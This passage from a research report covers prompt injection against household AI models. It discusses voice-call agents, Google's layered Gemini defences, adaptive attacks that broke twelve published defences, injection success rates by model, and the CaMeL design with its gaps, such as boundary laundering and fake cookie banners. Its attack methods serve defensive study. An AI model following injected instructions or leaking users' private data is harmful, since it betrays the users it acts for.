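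Earlier work on jailbreaking also suggests that persistence helps attackers. In methods such as PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, an attacker uses the model's replies to adjust the next attempt, and can eventually get past its safety rules. But these methods aim to make a model produce forbidden text. A patient's date of birth is not forbidden in itself, since the assistant may have good reason to give it to the real dental practice.

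The closest evidence on speech comes from two papers. *VoxPrivacy* found that most open models were poor at keeping one person's secrets from another, and Liu and colleagues tested disguised spoken commands in *Piggybacking on Perception*.

Neither study involved a phone call, Muse or Call for Me, so their results may not apply to these. In Liu and colleagues' study, the attacker spoke while the user was also giving commands. On a call, the assistant could in principle treat everything it hears as coming from an outsider, which should make false commands easier to reject. But it has to cooperate with that outsider to get the appointment, and it would be useless if it refused every unexpected question.

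Honest businesses can also talk an assistant into exceeding its task. One Meta employee asked Muse to negotiate a bill with an internet and cable provider, whose staff may well be trained to sell more expensive packages. If the assistant accepts a two-year contract to get a lower monthly price, it hasn't been attacked, but the user may not have wanted the contract. Google avoids some of this risk by ruling out financial transactions.

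### Limiting what the assistant can give away

An assistant on a phone call always has two of the three powers in Meta's rule, receiving untrusted input and communicating externally, because the person who may be manipulating it also hears its replies. Developers can therefore limit only the private data and other tools the assistant has during the call.

To reschedule a dentist appointment, a separate model could make the call with only the patient's name, the existing appointment and a few acceptable times. The receptionist could not persuade that model to reveal the rest of the calendar, because the model would not have it. Google's rule that Gemini share only approved details would give similar protection if Google's software withheld everything else from the model. If Gemini had the other details and was only instructed not to share them, the protection would depend on Gemini resisting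 persuasion.

The calling model should also be unable to edit the calendar. After the call, ordinary software could extract the new date and time, check that they fall within the range the user allowed, and ask the user to approve the change. The software would ignore anything else the receptionist said. This design would not catch a false appointment time within the allowed range, but it would stop the call from affecting unrelated calendar entries.

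The live transcript is a weaker safeguard. A user can interrupt before the assistant agrees to something, but can't take back a home address once the assistant has said it. Many users will delegate a call because they are busy, so they may not be watching the transcript. The assistant could pause to ask for approval, but then someone at the practice has to wait and may hang up.

### Call-centre staff behind Muse's calls

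An AI assistant's calls may be made by a person, which users might not expect. In September 2026, *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026), published by 404 Media, reported that Meta was testing calls made by people in a call centre. An internal announcement told employees that Muse could now pass requests to "a trained human agent, who places the call and works it through". According to one employee, a tester who learned only afterwards that a person had made the call was worried about the information they had shared.

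Reuters also reported the same day that Meta had switched on the option for half of its employees, who could opt out (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*). A transcript showed that one contractor had made a racist reference during a call. A Meta vice president apologised, said it had been a mistake to start without proper disclosures, and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now. Meta's spokesperson described employees' feedback as "overwhelmingly positive" and promised disclosures before any public release.

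The vice president's reason for using people was that human callers raised the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) describes the AI's rate as much lower, but the post quoted by Reuters calls it only "lower" and gives no figure, so it is hard to judge how much the contractors helped.

Both reports concern a test on employees, and neither shows that contractors handle calls for today's paying subscribers. The test still shows that a company can change who hears a user's private details without the user noticing any difference in the app. Someone who asks for a dental appointment might mention pain, medication or anxiety because they think they are talking to software. If a person makes the call, an outside contractor may learn those details even if the dentist never does.

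Technical protections for the assistant do not protect users' data when a human contractor makes the call. Meta had promoted Muse's isolated virtual machine, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* that this describes where the software runs, not what happens when a person makes the call. Meta told employees that the contractors had been trained extensively to protect data, and one employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. It would be better to ask the user before passing a request to a contractor, and to share only the details needed for that call.

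Calls also expose the person at the other end, whose words go into a recording or transcript. Google promises in *Learn how Hold for Me & Direct My Call keeps your data secure* that audio and transcripts from Hold for Me, an older feature that waits on hold, do not go to Google unless the user shares them. But the user does the talking in that feature, so the promise does not establish what happens to the receptionist's words when Gemini holds the conversation.

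### Why a business should trust the caller

Some businesses refuse to talk to an AI. A Meta employee who used Muse to call his insurance company reported that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". Staff may be tired of automated sales calls, or unsure whether they are allowed to discuss a customer's account with software. An assistant that hid that it was an AI might get further, but it would deceive the person who answered.

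European Union law now limits that option. Constantin reports that since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that anyone who talks to their system learns at the start of the conversation that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the duty also applies to providers based outside the EU. It applies regardless of who the customer is, so it protects the receptionist as well as the user.

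US federal law has focused on consent. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law generally requires prior consent for artificial-voice calls to mobile and home phones, but not to business landlines. A hairdresser who takes bookings on a mobile may therefore have more protection than a dental practice that uses a landline. The ruling did not require callers to disclose that they were using AI, although Google's assistant does.

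The person who answers needs to know why the assistant is calling, as well as that it is an AI. Mehta (2026), in *#38*, had an assistant call a friend and found that it did not explain its reason for calling well enough. A receptionist also needs to know whether the patient really asked for the change. Anyone could have an assistant claim to represent a patient, just as anyone can phone and pretend to be one, but software makes it easier to try this with many practices.

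Call for Me uses the user's own phone number, which a practice can compare with its records. This is better than an unfamiliar number such as Instinct's, but callers can fake their caller ID. For a sensitive change, the practice could send a code or link to the number it has on file for the patient and wait for approval. The patient would have to approve the change personally, because if the assistant could read and answer the message, the approval would show only that the assistant had access to the patient's phone.

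Such checks would also give businesses an alternative to hanging up. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, asks whether British organisations might have to accept an AI caller as a "reasonable adjustment", a change that makes a service accessible to disabled people. He also worries that people will misuse equality law to force their assistants on businesses. But for someone who cannot easily use a phone, a practice that rejects every AI caller may be refusing the only way they can call without another person's help.

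## Training and filters: Google's defence of Gemini and attackers who adapt to it

An assistant that phones a dental practice has to use what the receptionist says, such as a new appointment time, without taking orders from them. The same problem arises with emails, invitations and recordings. Developers have mostly responded by training models to ignore injected instructions and by filtering out suspicious content. Google has reported in detail how well these defences work for Gemini. They look much more effective against old attacks than against attackers who adapt to them.

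### Why models confuse data with commands

Software labels the text in a model's context as the developer's instructions, the user's words or the output of tools, and training teaches the model to give the developer and the user priority. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the model has learned only a tendency to respect them, so they are no more binding than the written warnings that Willison distrusts. An attacker can also imitate the labels, as Nassi and colleagues did when they ended an invitation's title with what looked like the start of a user's message.

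A model also cannot ignore every request in outside content, because users sometimes ask it to follow someone else's instructions, as in "Answer Anna's questions" or "Do what the plumber's email asks." The assistant has to judge which of the sender's requests the user would want it to carry out, and an attacker can present a harmful action as a necessary part of the task.

SQL injection, the attack on databases that gave prompt injection its name, has a reliable remedy called the parameterised query. In the attack, a visitor to a website enters a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, where the site asks for something else, such as a surname. With a parameterised query, the website sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure separately from the surname. The database can then treat whatever the visitor typed only as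 a value to look up.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection behind the name "prompt injection" has become dangerous. He had noticed that security professionals with a background in websites assumed the two problems were alike, so they may expect an equivalent of SQL's parameterised query. A database handles commands and data by different mechanisms, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so no part of its input can safely hold untrusted text. He thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

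David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A developer who accepts this will expect the model to be fooled occasionally and plan to limit the damage. He suggests that a task may not suit a language model if even a rare failure would be intolerable.

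His argument applies to a model that reads commands and untrusted text together. It does not rule out using software around the model to keep the two apart, and he recommends fixed safeguards of that kind over trying to keep malicious text out.

### Google's layers

Google describes its approach as layered. The Hacker News (2025) reported in June 2025 that the company aimed to make attacks more difficult, expensive and complex, which is a more modest goal than preventing them. Besides training the model itself, SC Media lists these protections for Gemini:

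- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in incoming content and filter them out.
- Reminders in the model's context, which Google calls "security thought reinforcement", steer it back to the user's task.
- Link checks remove suspicious web addresses and images that could carry data to an attacker.
- Confirmations ask the user to approve risky actions.
- Notices tell the user when Gemini has blocked a suspected attack.

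The layers act at different stages of an attack. If a classifier misses an invitation with instructions for Gemini to send meeting titles to a web address, the reminder may still keep the model on task, and the link check may remove the address. If each of three layers independently stopped 90% of attacks, one in a thousand would get past all three.

The layers are not independent. Classifiers, reminders and training all rely on a model to recognise that a request is suspicious, so text that looks like routine office correspondence can get past all three. Link checks and confirmations are more independent because ordinary software can enforce them, but Miggo's calendar attack did not need an outside link, and Yair's silent question showed that a confirmation can also fail.

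Google keeps revising these defences, and wrote in a later post that indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". According to a summary by daily.dev, the company collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variations of them, and retrains its classifiers on the results. The summary also lists fixed rules about which tools Gemini may use one after another, and these rules do not depend on how convincing the attacker's text is.

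### Google's test of a stolen passport number

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team attacked the company's own models. In the calendar test, a conversation with Gemini already contains the user's passport number, and the user asks for a summary of a meeting invitation written by the attacker. The attack succeeds if Gemini uses its event-editing tool to put the number in the event's description, where the attacker can read it. Eight months after the paper, Miggo reported a theft by the same route. In the email test, Gemini reads a message from the attacker, and the attack succeeds if Gemini sends the passport number to the attacker's address.

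As in other indirect attacks, the attacker has to write the text without seeing the conversation. The report expresses this as a search for the text x that maximises

E[A(M(u, d, x), d)]

u is the user's request, d is the private data and M(u, d, x) is the model's output. A equals 1 if that output contains a correct call to the attacker's chosen tool that includes the private data, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over many conversations, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. The researchers invented thousands of conversations, prepared the attacks on some and measured success on others.

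They automated the search in three ways. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes wordings and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely Gemini was to comply. TAP ("tree of attacks with pruning") develops several wordings in parallel and drops the less promising ones. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make Gemini more likely to comply. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences, in every scenario at least one method worked more than 70% of the time, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

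The researchers then tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar test. They first attacked each defence with texts prepared against the undefended model, then let the attack programs practise against the defence itself. These adaptive attacks did at least as well as the earlier texts in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence. The researchers suspect that in the other eight, the defence gave the attack program poor feedback without making the model safe.

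A filter that flags improbable-looking text did badly even against attacks that had not adapted to it. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because two of the three attack methods produce normal sentences. A warning placed after the untrusted content worked much better, reducing the adaptive TAP attack's success rate to 10.8%. Similar advice with examples, placed before the content, did little. But the warning included an instruction not to reveal private information, which would also hinder a user who wants Gemini to give an airline their passport number.

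### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks together with the responses it should have given. Shi and colleagues used their attack programs to produce thousands of texts that had fooled Gemini. For each one they generated a safe response, mostly by adding the warning to the model's context, and kept only responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. They then trained Gemini 2.5 to give such responses without the warning. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar test shows how well the training works on a tool it didn't cover.

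The table gives the success rates of attacks prepared separately for each model. Both are Flash models, the faster and cheaper versions of Gemini.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

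The report summarises this as a reduction of about 47%. That figure is the average drop in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. It averages over attack methods, but a real attacker would use whichever method works best. By that measure, the calendar attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

Training seems to have taught Gemini to resist strings of random tokens, even with a tool that was not used in the training. It helped less against persuasive sentences. The researchers think this may be partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable in general, since models that are better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's. The two models differ in more than this training, so one cannot tell from the table exactly how much the training contributed. The training did not make Gemini noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, although earlier research had given developers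 reason to fear that it would.

In a weaker test, the researchers tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run only this test.

Combining the training with the warning reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar test to 6.2%. This supports layering defences, but the warning alone had already reduced the rate to 10.8% on the older model, so it probably accounts for most of the protection. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one tool call, and might work less well against attacks with several steps.

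All these rates are for the model alone. The classifiers, link checks and confirmations also protect Gemini's users, so an attack on the actual product should succeed less often, though the report doesn't measure by how much.

### Twelve published defences

The Gemini team's warning about old attacks applies to much of the research on defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of these had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and seven of its members had also worked on the Gemini report.

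Defences that change the prompt were among the weakest. Spotlighting adds markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. Attackers often presented the harmful action as something the assistant had to do before it could finish the user's task, and repeating the task does not help against that.

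Training on known attacks did no better. Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from a reported 2% to 96%. StruQ, another trained defence, failed in every case the researchers tried. The successful attacks often imitated messages from the developer, which confirms that role labels give little protection.

The team also tested four filters. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the attack texts looked harmless, as Miggo's did, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail.

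The MELON defence runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. It raises an alarm if the assistant calls the same tools, because the outside content must then have caused the calls. This resembles the comparison of two plans that Nassi and colleagues recommended for Gemini. The attack program got past MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% of the time once the researchers gave it the design. It found texts that caused harm only in the run with the user's real request.

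Human attackers did better than an automated search. In a competition with more than 500 participants, the contestants together broke every combination of defence and scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that a stranger sending an email would not have. They set no tight limit on computing power, and in attacks on filters, the attacking program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They say this is normal practice in security, where a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. Their results therefore show that a determined attacker can get through, but give little indication of how often ordinary users will face one. The researchers still consider filters worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks using few resources.

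### Recent figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Newer models resist injection much better. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic's system cards (safety reports) for its models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat compares different settings for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the next two models in the table.

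| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
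| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |

The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack while coding, but failed in most cases when it operated a screen and the attacker could keep trying. A household assistant that reads mail and clicks through websites is closer to the screen-operating case. None of these tests used sound, so they don't measure resistance to a spoken command or an altered recording.

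Opus 5's result in July 2026 is the best evidence so far that developers can make injection rare. Its perfect score on 129 scenarios does not mean its failure rate is zero, because a model that failed in 2.3% of comparable scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called that model the company's most robust yet on the external injection benchmark. If Anthropic used the same test and number of attempts as before, attacks succeeded no more than 2.0% of the time. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for injection, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed their system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

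OpenAI and Google have published less. A VentureBeat comparison found only one score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from a test of known attacks on the model's connections to outside services, and no published prompt injection figures for Google's Gemini 3 series. The comparison predates both companies' current models. A score against known attacks is also weak evidence. The Gemini team's own set of attacks succeeded 18% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 94.6% of the time. The lack of Gemini 3 figures is odd given how open Google's 2025 report was, and it leaves Gemini's users unable to tell whether the calendar result has improved.

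### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model resists 99% of attacks and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. For Opus 4.5, where the success rate for one attempt was 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The model seems to have been reliably resistant in some scenarios and vulnerable in others, so trying again helped only in the vulnerable ones. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may improve.

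For Opus 5, a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts corresponds to roughly 0.13% per attempt, and the formula gives about 13% after 100. This projection is rough, but it shows why a rate means little without the number of attempts. Readers also need to know what the percentage counts. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a browser with new safeguards, where the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The share of environments in which the attacker eventually succeeded could be much higher.

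An attacker who sends one person 100 strange calendar invitations will probably be noticed. But the attacker can test messages on their own account with the same assistant and send only the one that works, or send one message to many people. If a message works on 1% of the users whose assistants read it, sending it to 10,000 such users will produce about 100 victims on average, even if the attempts aren't independent.

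David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their text, and that their failures leave traces, such as tool calls that the software rejected. A provider that monitors for these traces could spot an attack while the attacker is still practising. This works only if attackers practise on the provider's service rather than on a similar model they run themselves.

### Lower rates or a guarantee

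Developers argue for layered defences because they make attacks more expensive. An attack that needs a specialist, weeks of testing and a new text after each update is worth attempting against far fewer people than one that costs $10. Anthropic's browser tests support this argument: attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Better training may also strengthen defences further. Nasr and colleagues point out that image-recognition models became meaningfully robust when developers generated new attacks throughout training, though only against the kinds of attack they had generated.

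Shi and colleagues write that successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 remain possible, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025, according to The Decoder, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Google and David C differ on what an assistant should be allowed to do despite this risk. Google already lets Gemini send messages and control homes, and relies on its defences to keep failures rare. David C wants developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to decide on that basis which tools to provide.

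His position is safer for actions that the user can't undo, because a test can't show that a 2% failure rate will stay at 2% when someone invents a new attack. Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that, at best, testing fails to show that a defence is broken.

David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to what that person is allowed to do. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could still summarise it but could not open the windows, however persuasive the email was. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the assistant from adding the plumber's proposed appointment to the calendar, unless the user approved it or a design such as CaMeL could separate the plumber's information from the user's command.

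## CaMeL: a design that keeps the user's commands apart from outside data

Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which fixes a database command before anyone's data arrives. CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a system from Google DeepMind, comes close to one by adding software around the model. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model turns the user's request into a short program before the assistant reads any email or calendar entry. Ordinary software then runs the program, and text from outsiders can only supply values for it to use.

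### From two models to CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model has the tools but reads only the user's request. The quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted content but has no tools, and developers should expect an attacker to take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

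Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1, store the result as $VAR2, and display $VAR2. The privileged model never receives the text stored in either variable. The quarantined model's output may go to the privileged model only if the controller can verify it, for example by checking it against a fixed list of categories.

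*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces the principle to operating systems, where a program can handle strangers' input in a process that has few rights and must request anything sensitive through a narrow interface. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and he warned that one programming mistake could leak untrusted text to the privileged model and undo the protection.

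The DeepMind team also found that an attacker can misdirect the assistant without changing its plan. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can get that model to return a different address, and the assistant will send the document there. CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where every value came from and checking that record before each action (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

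### An email about a dentist's appointment

Suppose the user says, "Email my partner the time of my dentist's appointment." The real appointment is on Thursday at 3:30. An attacker has sent an invitation titled "Dentist" for Tuesday at 9:00, with instructions in its description to forward the user's latest emails to an outside address. The privileged model sees only the request and descriptions of the available tools. It might write this program:

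```
events  = search_calendar("dentist")
time    = ask_quarantined_model("When is the appointment?", events,
                                answer_type = date_and_time)
partner = look_up_contact("partner")
send_email(to = partner, text = "Dentist's appointment: " + time)
```

Real CaMeL programs use a restricted version of the Python programming language. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs them line by line and calls the tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that it attaches labels to each value, recording its sources and who may read it. A value calculated from another inherits that value's sources:

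| Value | Source | Could an outsider have written it? |
|---|---|---|
| `events` | The calendar | Yes |
| `time` | The quarantined model's reading of the events | Yes |
| `partner` | The user's contacts | No |
| Text of the email | The program and `time` | In part |

The attacker's instructions reach the quarantined model in the second step. It may try to follow them, but it has no tools, and the program contains no line that forwards mail. The privileged model cannot add one, because it has already written the program and never receives the quarantined model's answer. This protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's invitation is.

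Before the email is sent, the interpreter checks the rule for sending email, which might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. The partner's address comes from the user's contacts, so the email goes out. If the user had asked the assistant to write to the address in the calendar entry, that address would have carried the calendar's label, and the interpreter would have blocked the email or asked the user first.

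The appointment time has no such protection. The quarantined model may return Tuesday at 9:00, either because the attacker's instructions influenced it or because the false entry looks like an appointment. The label shows that an outsider could have supplied the time, but the rule has to allow such information in the text of an email, because otherwise the assistant could never pass any on. The partner then receives the wrong time.

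Requiring the answer to be a date and time at least keeps out links and sentences. If the program had accepted a summary of the entry instead, the attacker could have sent the partner a phishing message from the user's address. A stricter rule could accept only entries the user created, but it would also exclude a genuine invitation from the dental practice.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It has 97 tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, set in a simulated office with mail and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The benchmark combines each task with attackers' goals, such as emailing a security code to a stranger, and places the attack text where the assistant will come across it. A program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the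 assistant completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge because an attack that fools the assistant might fool the judge too.

CaMeL's creators wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises their result as eliminating nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on newer models. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinating agent, much as Google does in Gemini, and tried 949 combinations of task and attack on each model. The table gives the attack success rates. Multi-CaMeL is the researchers' extension of CaMeL for assistants with several agents.

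| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without CaMeL, so CaMeL adds almost nothing measurable to the newest models on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because these attacks did not adapt to the model, and adaptive attacks in a large public competition exposed weaknesses in every leading model it covered. The reason to use CaMeL is to protect against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

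CaMeL also makes assistants less capable. On a second benchmark, with 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, it lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. It has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing it, so the researchers added a description of the output format to every tool.

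These losses could be larger in a real product. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about recipients or data, so it never blocked an email or asked the user for approval. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped create CaMeL.

CaMeL also needs extra computing, because one model writes a program and another extracts values from what the tools return. Extracting values is easier, so a smaller and cheaper model could do it. Willison points out that this model might run on the user's device, in which case the company that provides the privileged model would never see the user's emails.

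### Gaps in the separation

Every attack that still succeeded when each agent used CaMeL exploited the way agents pass messages to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL-protected agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address.

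The coordinating agent's privileged model never received that instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a request to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinating agent as its user. The messaging agent's privileged model processed the attacker's sentence as part of a trusted command and wrote a program that also sent the email. The researchers call this boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL prevents it by sending the command and the outside data separately, which reduces the share of tasks completed on the industrial benchmark by a further 3.2 percentage points.

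CaMeL's labels can also miss information revealed by a step that the program skips. For example, a program might set a reply to "I'm free" and change it to "I'm busy" only if the calendar shows an event. If there is no event, the interpreter skips the change, and "I'm free" keeps its trusted label even though it reveals that the calendar shows no event. Garby, Gordon and Sands identify this kind of flaw in CaMeL's tracking in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). CaMeL has a strict mode designed to fix this by labelling such choices too.

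One leaked yes or no is rarely serious, but the attacker may be able to learn more in other ways. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that an attacker who can see the details of refused requests may learn about the private notes behind them, but that seeing only which tool the interpreter refused is harmless. CaMeL's guarantee therefore depends on careful programming as well as on its design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests replacing Python with a language built for security, because Python's flexibility makes it hard to analyse in advance where information will go.

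### Requests that depend on what the assistant reads

The privileged model has almost nothing to write a program from when the user says "Do what the plumber's email asks". *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 tasks that share this problem. In each one, the assistant has to change its plan after reading something and follow a helpful instruction from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any of the tasks. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 60%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but that protection is not much use if the assistant cannot finish the user's task.

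CaMeL looks better than this on AgentDojo because, by Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of that benchmark's 97 tasks require a change of plan. All of AgentDyn's tasks require one. Neither benchmark shows how common such requests are in a household. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think that an email and calendar assistant should very rarely need outside text to determine its steps. This is plausible for the dentist's appointment, but people often delegate a task to avoid working out the steps themselves.

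Vague requests are also a problem for other defences. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action than when the user named the action. CaMeL avoids this danger mostly because it cannot carry out such requests. An assistant could instead read out the plumber's email and let the user say which parts to act on. This gives the privileged model a clear command but leaves some of the work to the user.

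Several designs from 2026 try to make advance planning more flexible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie banner. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The assistant kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

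An attacker cannot add a branch to such a program but can influence which existing branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program included a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the assistant clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's website. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model, but they expect any such defence to make attacks less likely to succeed without guaranteeing protection.

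*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the separation differently. It lets a model keep its tools after reading untrusted content, but software restricts their use afterwards. An assistant that has read the plumber's email might still be allowed to look up the user's free times, but not to send them to anyone. This resembles the rule David C recommends.

DRIFT, another alternative, starts with a plan, then checks proposed changes along the way and allows some. On AgentDyn, it completed 30% to 37% of tasks with three commercial models, and at most 3.1% of attacks succeeded. DRIFT and AgentDyn share some authors. The attacks were also standard ones, so a determined attacker might do better.

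### Who writes the rules

The rule about recipients is harder to write when it has to account for the label for permitted readers. The user's partner is not on the guest list for the dentist's appointment, so a strict rule would block an email that the user has explicitly requested. Someone has to decide whether the request itself counts as permission, and make similar decisions for every other tool.

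CaMeL's creators acknowledge that users would have to specify and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through and hopes for well-chosen defaults. A provider could probably write sensible defaults for email and calendars, where each tool has a clear purpose. Writing them is much harder for an assistant that clicks on a screen because, as Foerster and colleagues point out, the same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer.

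If the rules are too strict, the assistant has to keep asking for approval, and the CaMeL paper warns that this can cause user fatigue. Tracking sources can reduce the number of questions, because the interpreter needs to ask only when outside data affects something sensitive. The email to the partner would need no approval, while one to an address found in an invitation would. The number of questions in an ordinary week will depend on the rules and on how often the user deals with new people.

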